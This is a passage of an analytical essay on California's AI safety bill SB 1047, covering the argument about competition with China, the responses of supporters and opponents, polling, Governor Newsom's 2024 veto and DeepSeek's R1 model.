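Wiener answered the objection about kill switches on 11 August in *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047*. He wrote that developers had to be able to shut down a model only while it was in their possession, and the text of the bill supports him. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), a staff analysis from June, had already assured open-source developers that the models they downloaded would not contain "an immutable kill switch". Lofgren and Eshoo did not repeat the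 objection in their letter to Rivas.

This reply did not rebut the first step of the main argument. Wiener mentioned "multiple substantial changes" he had made for the open-source community but did not directly address liability for what other people did with a released model. The June version of the bill extended a developer's duty to prevent critical harm even to copies whose safety features someone else had removed.

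The eight members objected that developers could not fully control how other people used their models. Mozilla (2024) and the open-source AI organizations EleutherAI and Hugging Face had written to Wiener on 8 August asking for changes to protect open source. Mozilla's president, Mark Surman, later told Roll Call that a developer could do all the proper safety tests and still be liable after another party modified its model. His claim overstates the risk under the final text, which required reasonable care and allowed penalties only after harm or an imminent threat. But nobody can recall weights once they are public, so a developer would have had to guess before release what a court would later consider reasonable.

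Gandhi pointed to a rule that moved responsibility to anyone who spent more than $10 million fine-tuning an open model. This would have protected the original developer when another large company rebuilt its model, but not in the cases that would worry a developer most, when a small group misused the model unchanged or removed its safeguards for much less than $10 million.

The second step, from liability to fewer releases, is plausible, but only for the largest future models. Lofgren wrote that developers would "stop releasing open-source models", but the bill's thresholds excluded every model known at the time. Existing open-weight models could therefore have stayed available, and developers could have kept releasing smaller ones.

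Lofgren also cited a July report in which the federal National Telecommunications and Information Administration advised the government to monitor open-weight models but not restrict them "at this time". The report was good evidence against restricting the models of 2024, but weaker evidence against a bill aimed at more powerful models that did not yet exist.

The third step, access for researchers, is the most persuasive part of the argument, because no university could easily spend $100 million training one model. In a summary of the opposition's case, the California Chamber of Commerce reported that Li had asked how universities would train the next generation of AI leaders without access to the right models and data. Andrew Ng told KQED that fewer open releases would make AI less safe, because researchers would find it harder to study the most advanced systems and spot problems. CalCompute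 might have made up for some of the loss by giving researchers computing power, but Lofgren and Eshoo noted that its funding was unclear.

The argument's last step, that the national position would weaken, has the least support. Lofgren's example of a discovery made in the open was the transformer, the design behind today's language models, which Google researchers described in a 2017 research paper. SB 1047 put no limits on publishing papers, so the example shows the value of open science but not of releasing the weights of a model that cost $100 million.

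Harm to American research would not necessarily weaken America's position relative to China, because Chinese developers can read the same papers and download the same weights. If American companies stopped releasing their largest models, Chinese developers would lose access to them too. The United States would fall behind as a result only if its own start-ups and universities depended on those models more than Chinese developers did, or if Chinese open-weight models took their place. Both were possible, but Lofgren offered no evidence about either.

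In the letter to Rivas, Lofgren and Eshoo wrote that California could not stop developers in another state from releasing open models, which Californians would then get over the internet. They meant this to show that the bill would do little to keep dangerous models away from criminals, but it also further weakens the argument about competition with China. If the models still came out in Texas, American researchers would still have them, and the United States would lose very little to China.

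If Wiener was right that developers could not escape the bill by moving to another state, the bill could have harmed American research, but it could also have improved safety. Lofgren and Eshoo could argue that the bill was easy to evade or that it would seriously reduce American open-weight releases, but each claim weakens the other.

### The debate in Sacramento

Legislative staff in Sacramento had answered objections to SB 1047 well before the letters from Congress arrived. In its analysis for a hearing on 18 June, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection used the synopsis of the bill to "set the record straight". The staff wrote that the requirements were not onerous and would not impose "exorbitant costs" on start-ups that wanted to train large models. They also wrote that the risk assessments broadly matched national and international guidelines, as well as procedures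 that developers said they already followed.

None of these points is about foreign competition, so the staff evidently did not consider China one of the objections that most needed an answer in June. The overlap with existing procedures is still relevant to the China race argument, because it suggests that the bill would not have delayed developers much. The executive summary of the Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), written for a hearing on 2 April, names the Chamber of Progress and a coalition of industry associations as the bill's opponents and does not mention China either.

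Lobbyists also led with arguments other than competition with China. On 23 August, five days before the Assembly's final vote, the California Chamber of Commerce's *Floor Alert* (2024) urged members to vote no. It began by calling the bill "fundamentally flawed", and it called for a national approach so that AI rules would not differ from state to state. CalChamber's earlier summary of the case against the bill emphasized liability, open source and the state's economy. The summary quoted Lofgren's sentence about American competitiveness without adding a reference to China. It also quoted a statement by AI researchers at California universities, who feared that the bill would "weaken California's position as a global AI hub".

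The state's finances also mattered. Wiener told KQED that he had made the August amendments, which removed a proposed new state office, largely to improve the bill's chances with legislators and Newsom while California faced a "massive budget deficit". This is direct evidence of what he thought would win votes, and it concerns the state budget rather than how fast American companies could train models.

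KQED reported that the bill passed the Assembly Appropriations Committee along party lines. Its article on the Assembly's final vote quotes critics on open source, bureaucracy and innovation, but attributes no argument about China to any state legislator. Staff summaries and news reports omit most of what members say, so someone may have raised China in a hearing or on the floor. Still, these documents repeatedly mention cost, start-ups and open source, and never mention China.

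Rivas, at least, had received the argument in writing nine days before the Assembly voted, but the Assembly still passed the bill. Lofgren and Eshoo had also sent Newsom a copy of their letter.

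## How supporters answered, and how they used China themselves

Scott Wiener answered the critics of SB 1047 in a letter to Y Combinator and Andreessen Horowitz on 1 July 2024, a letter to Zoe Lofgren on 11 August and a statement about OpenAI on 21 August. He did not mention China in any of them, but he argued that the bill would barely slow the large AI companies and would make the country safer, and both points bear on the argument about competition with China. Supporters could also use the bill's cybersecurity duty to make the security version of that argument.

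### Protecting model weights from theft

SB 1047 required developers to have cybersecurity protections against skilled and well-resourced attackers, and foreign intelligence services run some of the most capable hacking groups. Zvi, a supporter of the bill, explained in the blog post *Guide to SB 1047* that a developer's safety plan had to include measures against theft of the model.

An American developer might spend years on research, months on training and more than $100 million on computing power to produce a model's weights. A rival that steals the file skips all of that. It still needs chips to run the model, but far fewer than it would need for training, and it can fine-tune the model to remove the safeguards. The rival does not get the staff or chips to build the next model, so the American lead would reopen when the developer finished a successor, unless the rival could steal that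 too.

A rough calculation shows why this could matter more than a delay. Suppose again that the lead is six months, or 26 weeks, and that complying with the bill makes each model two weeks late. If a theft would wipe out the whole lead for one generation of models, the bill would make up for the delay if it lowered the chance of theft by about eight percentage points per generation. Wiener didn't estimate how much the bill would reduce the chance of theft, and the opponents didn't estimate the delay.

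The argument about theft applies only to developers that keep their weights secret, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, because a Chinese company doesn't need to steal a model whose weights Meta has already published.

The duty would also have overlapped with what companies said they were already doing. Senator Scott Wiener's office acknowledged in a release on the bill that several large Californian developers had voluntarily committed to measures including cybersecurity protections. SB 1047 would have added a written protocol, a yearly outside audit and possible lawsuits by the attorney general. Developers would also have had to report a theft of weights within 72 hours if it increased the risk of a critical harm. A company with good security would have changed little, so most of the benefit would have come from companies that had promised more than they had done.

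It is less clear whether "reasonable" protections would have stopped a foreign government. *A major flaw in SP1047*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, criticized the bill for requiring developers to guard against such advanced attackers. Intelligence services have broken into well-defended government networks, and an AI company could meet a reasonable standard and still have its model weights stolen. In that case, the duty would have made theft slower and harder but not impossible. The delay could still have protected part of the lead, because an old model is worth less to a thief than a new one.

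### Shanahan, Weber and the federal role in security

OpenAI's *Senate Bill 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), a letter dated 21 August, argued that AI's implications for national security called for federal regulation. Wiener replied the same day in a release from his office, *Senator Wiener Responds to OpenAI Opposition to SB 1047* (2024). He said that testing models for the ability to cause catastrophic harm "can only strengthen our national security" and cited endorsements from two former defense officials, Jack Shanahan and Andrew Weber.

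Shanahan, a retired Air Force lieutenant general, had directed the Defense Department's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center. In a statement included in Payment Expert's *CA Senator defends ‘highly reasonable’ SB 1047 AI bill against OpenAI concerns* (2024), he wrote that the bill offered practical ways to deal with "the most dangerous, near-term potential risks" to society and national security. He also hoped for a "harmonious balance between fostering American innovation and protecting the country". He did not name China or any other rival, and he did not discuss stolen weights.

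Weber had been assistant secretary of defense for nuclear, chemical and biological defense programs, and the bill's critical harms include those involving such weapons. Payment Expert named him as an endorser without quoting him. Wiener did not connect either endorsement to China when he introduced them.

The endorsements are useful evidence that people with long experience in defense did not think the bill endangered the country, but they are little evidence of how fast American companies could develop AI under it. Wiener's claim that testing could "only" strengthen security depends on the tests not slowing American developers enough to matter, which was the point in dispute.

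Opponents responded by warning that the bill would encroach on the federal government's national security responsibilities, according to Carnegie Endowment (2024). The California Chamber of Commerce went further, claiming in a heading of its September letter to Newsom that the bill risked making California "more vulnerable to global threats".

The federal government's greater knowledge of weapons matters less for the cybersecurity duty, because a state lawyer could find out whether a company limits access to its model weights and follows its own security plan. However, the federal government also has most of the knowledge about what foreign hackers can do.

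In *SB 1047 Final Takes and Also AB 3211*, Zvi doubted that OpenAI's objection was about who should regulate. He asked whether the company would support an identical federal law, and pointed out that it was backing AB 3211, a California bill on labeling AI-generated content that would also have affected companies far beyond the state. That support shows OpenAI accepted some state AI rules with national effects, though it could fairly reply that regulating image labels doesn't require knowledge of weapons.

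### Tests that developers had already promised

Wiener mainly answered the claim that the bill would slow American developers by arguing that they had already agreed to do the work it required. In *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z*, Wiener (2024) wrote that the large labs had publicly committed to the safety testing in the bill, and pointed to the voluntary commitments companies had made to the White House. In *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047*, he added the commitments they had made in Seoul and cited draft federal guidance as evidence that standards for such tests were being developed. He told Fortune (2024) that the bill would not "in any way impede innovation".

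If developers were going to run the tests anyway, the bill's extra burden would have been the cost of records, audits and legal advice. But Wiener also explained that promises were not enough because voluntary commitments "may shift and change as companies change leadership and face new competitive pressures". A law helps in that situation by making a company finish a test it would otherwise have cut short, and finishing it takes time.

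Wiener's two points are compatible only if the bill would have burdened companies very little while they kept their promises and more when they were tempted to break them. They would be most tempted when a competitor, perhaps a Chinese one, was about to overtake them. Opponents who worried about China could say that this was the worst time for a delay, while supporters could say that it was when a company was most likely to release something dangerous.

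The industry's letters suggest it objected less to testing than to enforcement. The coalition against the bill pointed out in a California Chamber of Commerce floor alert that many members had signed the White House commitments. In a September letter to Newsom, the Chamber said it would support "something similar" in a California executive order or a bill the following year, perhaps based on new federal safety standards.

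Enforceable tests do cost a company more than tests it has only promised, because it has to document them for a possible court case, pay an auditor and decide what "reasonable care" means. Andrew Ng complained in KQED's *California's Most Contested AI Bill Is Up for a Vote* that start-ups would spend money on lawyers, auditors and consultants "to guard against purely hypothetical risks". But the cost threshold excluded nearly all start-ups from the bill's main duties, so these expenses would have fallen mostly on companies that could afford them.

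Wiener also argued that the bill added little legal risk. He wrote that anyone harmed by a model could already sue its developer, whatever the size of the company. Only the attorney general could sue under SB 1047, and by Wiener's account only if a developer neglected its duties and a catastrophe followed. But the July version of the bill also allowed suits before a catastrophe. KQED reported that an August amendment removed the attorney general's power to sue over negligent safety practices before a catastrophe occurred, so opponents had some reason to fear early enforcement when they first complained about it.

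### Anthropic's letters

Anthropic's view of the costs mattered especially because it was developing frontier models itself. In July the company told Wiener that it could support the bill only with changes. KQED reported that Anthropic wanted fewer "rigid, ambiguous, or burdensome rules". One of its main requests was to hold companies liable after a catastrophe instead of enforcing safety standards beforehand.

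Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote to Newsom on 21 August, after the legislature had adopted many of the company's suggestions. He described the amended bill as "halfway between our suggested version and the original bill". Zvi thought this undersold the changes and estimated that Anthropic had received at least 75 percent of what it wanted, weighted by importance. Amodei believed the bill's "benefits likely outweigh its costs", but added that the company was "not certain of this".

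The letter listed three advantages:

- Developers would have to write safety and security plans and be honest with the public about them.
- A clearer standard of care would discourage companies from causing harm.
- The bill would push forward the science of reducing AI risks.

Anthropic still disliked some remaining powers to act before harm occurred, the bill's treatment of court orders, and the requirement that operators of large computing clusters verify their customers' identities. None of the section headings that Zvi reproduced from the letter are about foreign competition. Amodei emphasized how fast AI was progressing and concluded that regulation had to be very adaptable.

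The Los Angeles Times noted that Anthropic's letter was not an endorsement. The letter is still better evidence about the bill's burden than Wiener's assurances, since Anthropic would have suffered if the bill had made it uncompetitive. Elon Musk, whose company xAI was also building large models, wrote on 26 August that it was "a tough call" but that California should probably pass the bill. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it. Because the developers disagreed, their positions don't establish how much the bill would have slowed them, but they are evidence against the claim that no company could comply and remain competitive.

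### China's own rules on generative AI

Supporters could also have questioned whether only American developers would face a burden. China's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* took effect in August 2023 and apply to services offered to the public in mainland China. If a service could influence public opinion or mobilize people, the provider must carry out a security assessment and file information about its algorithm with the authorities. In practice, officials review major chatbots before public release, whereas SB 1047 had no comparable approval step.

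Wiener did not mention these rules in either letter or in his statement about OpenAI, and neither did Kohler in setting out the arguments on both sides in September. The opponents had come across the subject, because the New York Times article that Andreessen Horowitz cited described how censorship constrained Chinese AI companies.

An opponent could answer that the Chinese rules mainly regulate content. They require generated material to uphold "core socialist values" and forbid material that threatens the state. Enforcing those requirements is different from testing whether a model can help someone build a weapon. The rules also exempt research and internal use. A Chinese laboratory could train a more powerful model, or supply one to the military, without going through the process for a public chatbot.

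Using the rules to defend SB 1047 has a further problem. Chinese developers were already subject to them in mid-2024, so any delay the rules caused was already part of the gap between the two countries. A new California law would have added a burden only on the American side. The rules help supporters more as evidence about the effects of regulation. Chinese companies were catching up while officials reviewed their products, which suggests that a developer can make rapid progress under fairly intrusive rules.

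### Catastrophic misuse

Supporters answered the warnings about losing to China by weighing the bill's burdens against the danger that somebody would use an American model to cause a disaster. Wiener told Lofgren that the bill addressed "severe and very tangible risks to national security and public safety", including new pathogens and cyberattacks that could shut down the electric grid or the banking system. He cited Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at MIT, who expected that advanced models would soon be able to create novel pathogens and said that "today we cannot defend against those things".

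Kohler quoted Amodei's warning that Anthropic's work with biodefense and cyber experts pointed to serious misuse "perhaps in as little as 1-3 years". Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the methods behind today's AI, called for "legislation with real teeth" in *Senator Wiener’s Landmark AI Bill Heads to the Governor*, a release from Wiener's office. These statements support the claim that the danger was growing, but they do not show how much of it SB 1047 would have removed, which also has to go into the comparison.

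Nathan Calvin, senior policy counsel at the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which co-sponsored the bill, came closer to the subject of China. He told KQED that AI could enable "hackers and foreign states to take down critical infrastructure". If he was right, leading in AI would not by itself protect the United States, because a hostile government could steal an American model, download it or sign up for an account, and then use it against the country. The bill's cybersecurity requirement addressed theft, and its testing requirement was meant to reveal dangerous abilities before release.

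The most direct reply came from the venture capital firm Khosla Ventures, which argued that China having more advanced AI would be "a substantially larger risk" to Americans than the slim chance of AI becoming sentient. The comparison left out most of what the bill covered. People can worry that someone will use AI to attack a power grid without believing that AI will become sentient. And if the main danger is advanced AI in China's hands, protecting American model weights from theft is one of the more obvious precautions.

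Wiener also warned Y Combinator and Andreessen Horowitz that a disaster could destroy public trust and "negate the industry's license to experiment", so a law that prevented one would also protect the pace of American development. The argument is plausible, particularly if an accident led Congress to hastily impose much stricter rules. But it depends on the bill preventing the disaster. Wiener could not show that it would, and his opponents could not show that it would put China ahead.

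### Polls of Californians

Both sides used polls to claim public support. The AI Policy Institute, a think tank that The American Prospect described as "pro-regulation", surveyed Californians several times. Its *SB 1047 Survey* (2024) reported the July results, and its *Poll* reported those from early August. In September the institute wrote its questions with Dean Ball, a critic of the bill, and published the results in *2.5x More Voters Support SB1047 than Oppose it in Collaborative Poll*.

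The polling firm Bold Decision got a very different result, which Rosenblatt (2024) reported in the memo *California Statewide Survey regarding AI*. The American Prospect attributed the poll to the Chamber of Commerce.

| Poll, 2024 | Support | Oppose | Arguments against the bill that respondents read |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Policy Institute, 9 July | 59% | 20% | It would harm innovation and "push companies outside of California" |
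| AI Policy Institute, 4–5 August | 65% | 25% | It would harm AI innovation in California |
| Rosenblatt, 9–12 August | 28% | 46% | Companies might move "out of state or out of the country" |
| AI Policy Institute with Ball, 13–14 September | 62% | 25% | It would harm open-source AI and concentrate power in the industry |

Much of the difference comes from how the questions were worded. Bold Decision told respondents that the bill would create an agency "to determine how AI models can be developed" and could fine "small startup companies" tens of millions of dollars. Its question did not mention cyberattacks, biological weapons or the $100 million threshold. Wiener said the question described "a made-up bill no one is authoring". The AI Policy Institute's July question was slanted the other way. It included the claim that supporters of the bill were "fear mongering", which may have made the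 opponents sound unreasonable. The September question is the fairest of the four, since a supporter and a critic of the bill agreed on it.

The security version of the argument depends on the bill's cybersecurity requirements, which were popular with Californians. In the July poll, 73 percent supported mandatory cybersecurity protections, testing, safety protocols and risk management, and in August 83 percent supported mandatory cybersecurity protections. *California Likely Voter Survey*, a memo on another poll, reported that two-thirds of voters did not trust AI companies to focus adequately on safety.

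None of the fifteen questions in the July poll mentions China, and neither do Bold Decision's five or the main question that Ball helped write. Bold Decision came closest with its phrase about companies leaving the country. A majority for the bill in these polls therefore does not show that Californians had considered the China race argument and rejected it, nor does the Bold Decision result show that they accepted it.

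## The veto of SB 1047 in September 2024

Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024, the day before his deadline, and did not mention China in his veto message. He had to veto the bill to stop it, because a California bill becomes law if the governor neither signs nor vetoes it (Lazzaro, 2024, *California Governor's desk overflows with AI bills*). The legislature could have overridden him with a two-thirds vote in both houses, but this required 54 votes in the Assembly, more than the bill had received there.

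### The veto message

Newsom (2024) began by writing that California was home to "32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies" and that it led the industry because of its universities, workforce and intellectual freedom. The figure appears to come from a Forbes list, which the bill's sponsors named in a joint release, *Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates* (2024). It measures how much of the industry is in California and doesn't show how close Chinese models were to American ones.

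Newsom's main objection was that the bill used training compute and cost to decide which models to regulate. He wrote that smaller, specialized models might turn out to be "equally or even more dangerous", so a law on the largest ones could give the public "a false sense of security". He ended that passage by warning about "curtailing the very innovation that fuels advancement in favor of the public good". Near the end of the message, he again worried about "unnecessarily thwarting the promise of this technology". In both places he described a loss to the public and did not mention a rival who would gain.

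Newsom also objected that the bill ignored whether a system was used in "high-risk environments", for critical decisions or with sensitive data. He wanted regulation to be based on an "empirical trajectory analysis", roughly a study of how AI's abilities are growing and where they are heading.

These objections have different implications for competition with China. Extending the bill to smaller models would have put duties on more American developers, including start-ups. Regulating how models are used could have moved the burden from frontier developers to the companies that deploy their models. Newsom proposed no specific rules, so it is unclear whether he wanted to regulate the industry more or less than SB 1047 would have.

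Newsom was clearer about who should regulate. He disagreed with those who said that California had no role in "regulating potential national security implications of this technology", and wrote that a "California-only approach may well be warranted", especially if Congress did not act. This put him at odds with OpenAI, whose main argument against the bill had been that these matters belonged to the federal government. He still gave federal experts some weight, citing the guidance the U.S. AI Safety Institute was developing as an example of evidence-based work.

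### Where the reasons came from

Opponents had already made most of these points in letters. Two trade groups, the Software & Information Industry Association and the Consumer Technology Association, sent Newsom one such letter two days after the Assembly passed the bill. SIIA and CTA (2024) came close to the China race argument without naming China. They made three claims that Newsom did not use: that SB 1047 would "weaken U.S. national security", steer users toward "less safe foreign models" and make it hard for American innovators to "maintain their edge internationally".

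The table matches his points with the people who had pressed them.

| Point in the veto message | Who had pressed it | Link to China |
|---|---|---|
| California is home to most of the leading AI companies | California Chamber of Commerce, which counted 35 of 50 | None |
| Size and cost are a poor guide to danger | California Chamber of Commerce | None |
| Rules should depend on how a system is used | California Chamber of Commerce; NetChoice and others, who wanted rules on "misuse" | None |
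| The bill could curtail innovation | Nearly all opponents | Andreessen Horowitz, Lofgren and Eshoo made one; Newsom did not |
| Rules need an empirical basis | Lofgren and Eshoo | None |
| The technology is in its infancy | Lofgren, about the science of AI safety; U.S. Chamber of Commerce, which called the bill "premature" | None |
| California has a role in national security | Wiener, against OpenAI | OpenAI cited China in arguing for federal rules |

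Newsom's wording most closely matches Lofgren's. He wrote that federal guidance was meant "to guard against demonstrable risks to public safety", and the same eight words appear in her letter to Wiener of 7 August, which the House Science Committee Democrats published. She had also contrasted "demonstrable" risks with "hypothetical" ones, a distinction Newsom drew in public in mid-September. Someone in his office had probably read her letter or a text that borrowed from it. Lofgren also warned about American competitiveness in that letter, and on 19 August she and Eshoo sent Newsom a copy of their letter about China's position. If his staff drew on her arguments, they used the one about evidence but not the one about competition.

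Supporters of the bill found the objection about smaller models hard to believe. The blog Astral Codex Ten, in an account based on anonymous sources among those supporters, said that nobody had opposed the bill for doing too little about small models. The California Chamber had in fact raised that point on 6 September, when it told Newsom that the bill was "simultaneously overly broad and too narrow", because cheaper models could still cause critical harms. But the Chamber opposed the whole bill and was not asking for stricter rules on start-ups, so the bill's supporters had good reason to doubt that a lower threshold would have won Newsom's signature.

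### Newsom's remarks that month

Newsom talked about SB 1047 on 17 September at Dreamforce, the software company Salesforce's conference in San Francisco, in a conversation with its chief executive, Marc Benioff. Benioff was a close friend of Newsom's and the godfather of his oldest child. The announcement by the Office of the Governor of California, *Governor Newsom Fireside Chat with Salesforce Chair & CEO Marc Benioff* (2024), listed AI, climate change and "California's business climate" among the topics.

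TechCrunch's *Governor Newsom on California AI bill SB 1047* (2024) is the fullest contemporary report of Newsom's comments on the bill. He said he wanted regulation that "supports risk taking, but not recklessness", and worried about the bill's "chilling effect, particularly in the open source community". He called AI "a space where we dominate" and said he wanted to keep that dominance, though he also felt responsible for dealing with "some of the more extreme concerns". He suggested that people had probably overstated how much SB 1047 would disrupt the industry overnight, and he worried more about the effect of signing several wrong bills over a few years.

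Newsom seems to have meant California when he said "we." Bloomberg's *Newsom Says He's Concerned About 'Chilling Effect' of AI Bill* (2024) interpreted his remark about wrong bills as being about the state's competitiveness, and TechCrunch also wrote about California's dominance. Neither quoted him on China, but both quoted only parts of a longer conversation, so he could have mentioned it at another point.

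Newsom had made a similar argument earlier that year at UC Berkeley, where he warned that over-regulation could put California "in a perilous position". The California Chamber quoted the line back to him in its request for a veto.

In an interview at the conference, Newsom described watching two leaders in the field argue backstage over whether he should sign the bill, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Careful not to stifle innovation, Newsom hesitates on major tech bills* (2024). He said his view of such a bill depended on how persuasive "the last person on the call" had been. If he was serious, he was still undecided less than two weeks before the veto, and the last arguments he heard may have mattered more than the August letters. No public record shows who made those last calls or what they said.

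### Concern for the American lead

Newsom may have vetoed the bill because he feared it would help China catch up. Lofgren and Eshoo had made that argument to him in writing, and the open letter asking him to veto the bill included Rahul Sood's question of whether he would rather see China or America win. His talk of dominance would fit a concern about America's lead as well as California's.

Commentators at the time rarely explained the veto this way. Roll Call came closest, reporting that groups wanting to protect "U.S. innovation" had helped defeat the bill, but it did not mention China. Nor did the opponents who celebrated:

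- Marc Andreessen, whose firm had raised China with Wiener in August, thanked Newsom for siding with "California Dynamism, economic growth, and freedom to compute".
- Google thanked him for "helping California continue to lead in building responsible AI tools", as Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024) reported.
- Andrew Ng, in *A Victory for Innovation and Open Source*, wrote "We won!" and said that open source had narrowly escaped a major blow.
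- Pelosi praised the veto within an hour, noting that "AI springs from California".

Short thank-you messages are weak evidence of why a governor acted, but they show that even people who had used the argument about a race with China credited him with something else.

A concern about China also does not explain why Newsom complained that the bill left out smaller models, why he defended the idea of a California-only approach, or why he did not mention that concern. Protecting America's lead over China would have been a respectable reason to give, unlike the influence of donors, which a politician might hide. In his veto message he claimed a role for California in national security, so he is unlikely to have left China out because he thought competition between countries was not a governor's business.

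### Concern for California's economy and taxes

There is much more direct evidence that Newsom was thinking about California's economy. He opened his veto message with the number of AI companies in the state. The same day, his office published *Governor Newsom announces new initiatives to advance safe and responsible AI* (2024), which has a section on "California's AI global leadership" and says that California accounts for a quarter of the patents and conference papers in generative AI.

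People who knew the state's politics also pointed to the tech industry's importance to California's economy and budget. White and Korte's Politico article *Gavin Newsom and Silicon Valley quash AI safety effort* (2024) quoted Kim-Mai Cutler, an investor active in San Francisco politics, who thought Newsom was unlikely to sign a bill against the wishes of the industry behind the largest swings in the state's income tax revenue. Jim Wunderman, whose Bay Area Council had signed a letter against the bill, said Newsom "gets that's the major business of the state". Todd O'Boyle of the Chamber of Progress, another opponent, told the Los Angeles Times that a healthy tech sector was critical to paying for California's social safety net.

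Newsom's other decisions fit this explanation fairly well. He had just vetoed a bill requiring human operators in driverless trucks, citing the need to balance worker protections with California's status as a leader in innovation. He signed 17 bills on generative AI that month, most of them about narrower problems such as deepfakes and digital copies of performers. On the day of the veto he signed SB 896, which required the state's emergency office to assess how AI might threaten critical infrastructure, including in ways that could cause mass casualties. SB 896 did not impose SB 1047's duties on frontier developers.

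But it is less clear why SB 1047 in particular would have been too expensive. Newsom doubted that it would disrupt the industry overnight, and Anthropic had told him that companies like itself could probably manage the compliance burden. He was also willing to upset technology companies on other subjects. That year he signed a bill restricting "addictive feeds" for children, despite opposition from the Chamber of Progress and NetChoice.

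In *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, Zvi pointed out that Newsom had worried about a chilling effect on smaller developers and then objected that the bill did not cover them. A broader law would have cost the state's start-ups more. Zvi thought the real reason for the veto was worry about the industry, successful lobbying, presidential ambition or some mixture of these. He did not suggest competition with China as a reason.

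### Pressure from donors, companies and Congress

Newsom had political reasons to avoid a fight with the bill's opponents. The Los Angeles Times reported that more than half a dozen technology executives and investors had each given over $100,000 to his campaign against the 2021 recall attempt. One was Ron Conway, an investor who also opposed SB 1047. Transformer's *Gavin Newsom has caved to the billionaires* reported that Andreessen Horowitz had hired Jason Kinney, a Newsom confidant, as a lobbyist. Google and Facebook together spent nearly $800,000 on lobbying the state in the first half of 2024, although that also covered dozens of other policies.

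Newsom also faced pressure from his own party. White and Korte reported that, before a key vote, Lofgren had personally urged other lawmakers to reject the bill. Pelosi was close to Newsom, and many people saw her intervention as an attempt to weaken Wiener, who was expected to compete with her daughter for Pelosi's seat in Congress. Catie Stewart, a political consultant who had worked for Wiener, told Politico that angering technology donors would be "a scary thing" for a governor considering a run for president.

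The bill's sponsors mostly blamed the tech industry for the veto. Teri Olle of Economic Security California Action said the defeat showed the "enduring power and influence of the deep pocketed tech industry", and Nathan Calvin told Politico that supporters had faced an industry unused to substantive regulation. Calvin also called the veto "an unnecessary and dangerous gamble with the public's safety". Jacobin's *With Newsom's Veto, Big Tech Beats Democracy* (2024) also attributed the veto to an industry pressure campaign.

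Wiener's statement, *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, concentrated on the reasons Newsom had given. Wiener said that Newsom's criticisms amounted to saying that the bill "doesn't go far enough, yet goes too far". He called any suggestion that it lacked a basis in empirical evidence "patently absurd", and said he would have welcomed Newsom's comments while there was still time to amend the bill. He told KQED, in *California Blinks*, that the governor's office had not engaged with his as the bill moved through the legislature. That lack of engagement makes the stated reasons look less decisive, because a governor who wanted a broader bill could have asked for one. It does not prove that Newsom was hiding his motives, since governors often stay out of negotiations on bills they have not decided about.

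Newsom also faced political pressure to sign the bill, including requests from more than 125 actors, directors and other entertainment figures and from the actors' union SAG-AFTRA. Brice (2024), in *California's governor vetoes controversial AI safety bill*, reported a YouGov poll in which nearly 80 percent of voters nationally supported the bill. Donations made in 2021 do not show that donors influenced Newsom's decision in 2024, since people also give to politicians who already agree with them. Newsom had been friendly with technology founders since the 1990s and may not have needed persuading. KQED added that his presidential ambitions were presumably on hold while Kamala Harris was running. His spokesperson, Bob Salladay, said that Newsom rejected "the friend-or-enemy framing about the tech industry".

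Thad Kousser, a political scientist at UC San Diego, gave KQED a less cynical explanation. He thought officials who could not predict the bill's effects might have heard many people in the industry call it dangerous and decided that "maybe the safer step is just vetoing". That would explain how opponents' letters could matter even if no single argument in them persuaded Newsom. It leaves open why he gave more weight to warnings about harm to the industry than to warnings about catastrophe, which also came from experts.

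### What influence the argument about China had

The documents show that the argument about competition with China reached Newsom before he decided on the bill, but not that he accepted it. He left it out of his veto message, and the reports of his September remarks quote nothing about China. OpenAI had used the argument to argue that regulation of these risks should be federal, and Newsom rejected that conclusion.

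The argument may still have influenced the veto without leaving evidence. Newsom could have had China in mind when he talked about dominance, or someone could have raised it in one of the late phone calls. The argument could also have encouraged members of Congress and investors to oppose the bill, which would have made a veto politically easier.

The argument about China probably had little indirect effect on the veto, because the opponents known to have used the argument had many other objections. Andreessen Horowitz objected mainly on other grounds, and Lofgren had publicly opposed the bill twelve days before she and Eshoo wrote that America's lead was not guaranteed.

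## DeepSeek and the governor's expert report, October 2024 to June 2025

On 20 January 2025, less than four months after Newsom vetoed SB 1047, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight reasoning model trained to work through a problem in steps before answering. R1 came close to the best American models, and its release gave both sides better evidence about the American lead than they had in 2024. Meanwhile, a group of academics was writing a report for Newsom on how California should regulate frontier models. They published a draft in March and the final version in June.

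### How close R1 came

DeepSeek built R1 from V3, a model it had released in December 2024. Epoch AI's *What went into training DeepSeek R1* compared R1's published scores with those of OpenAI's reasoning model o1, which scored higher on six of eleven benchmarks. Epoch thought o1's actual lead was probably a little larger, because companies tend to publish scores that favor their own models. But DeepSeek charged $2.20 per million tokens (short pieces of text) of output, while OpenAI charged $60. Epoch attributed most of that difference to OpenAI's larger profit margins.

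Epoch estimated, mainly from V3, that DeepSeek was about six months behind the leading American companies. The Washington Times (2025) reported that OpenAI had told senior federal officials much the same thing. OpenAI's Katrina Mulligan said the company had believed it was four to six months ahead of its competition, and that DeepSeek's progress then caught people off guard. Epoch's figure is an analyst's best guess and OpenAI's comes from an interested company, but the letters against SB 1047 had not included any estimate of the lead.

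### V3's training compute

The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), by DeepSeek's own researchers, gives enough detail to compare V3 with the compute threshold in both California bills. V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for any one token, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. Training takes about six operations per active parameter per token, two to run the model and four to work out how to adjust it. That gives:

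6 × (37 × 10^9) × (14.8 × 10^12) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 operations

This is about one-thirtieth of 10^26. DeepSeek turned V3 into R1 by training it further with reinforcement learning, in which the model tries many answers and software rewards the good ones. Epoch estimated the compute for the first round and suggested assuming that the second used about the same amount.

| Stage | Operations | Share of 10^26 |
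|---|---|---|
| V3's main training run | 3.3 × 10^24 | 3.3% |
| First round of reinforcement learning | 0.6 × 10^24 | 0.6% |
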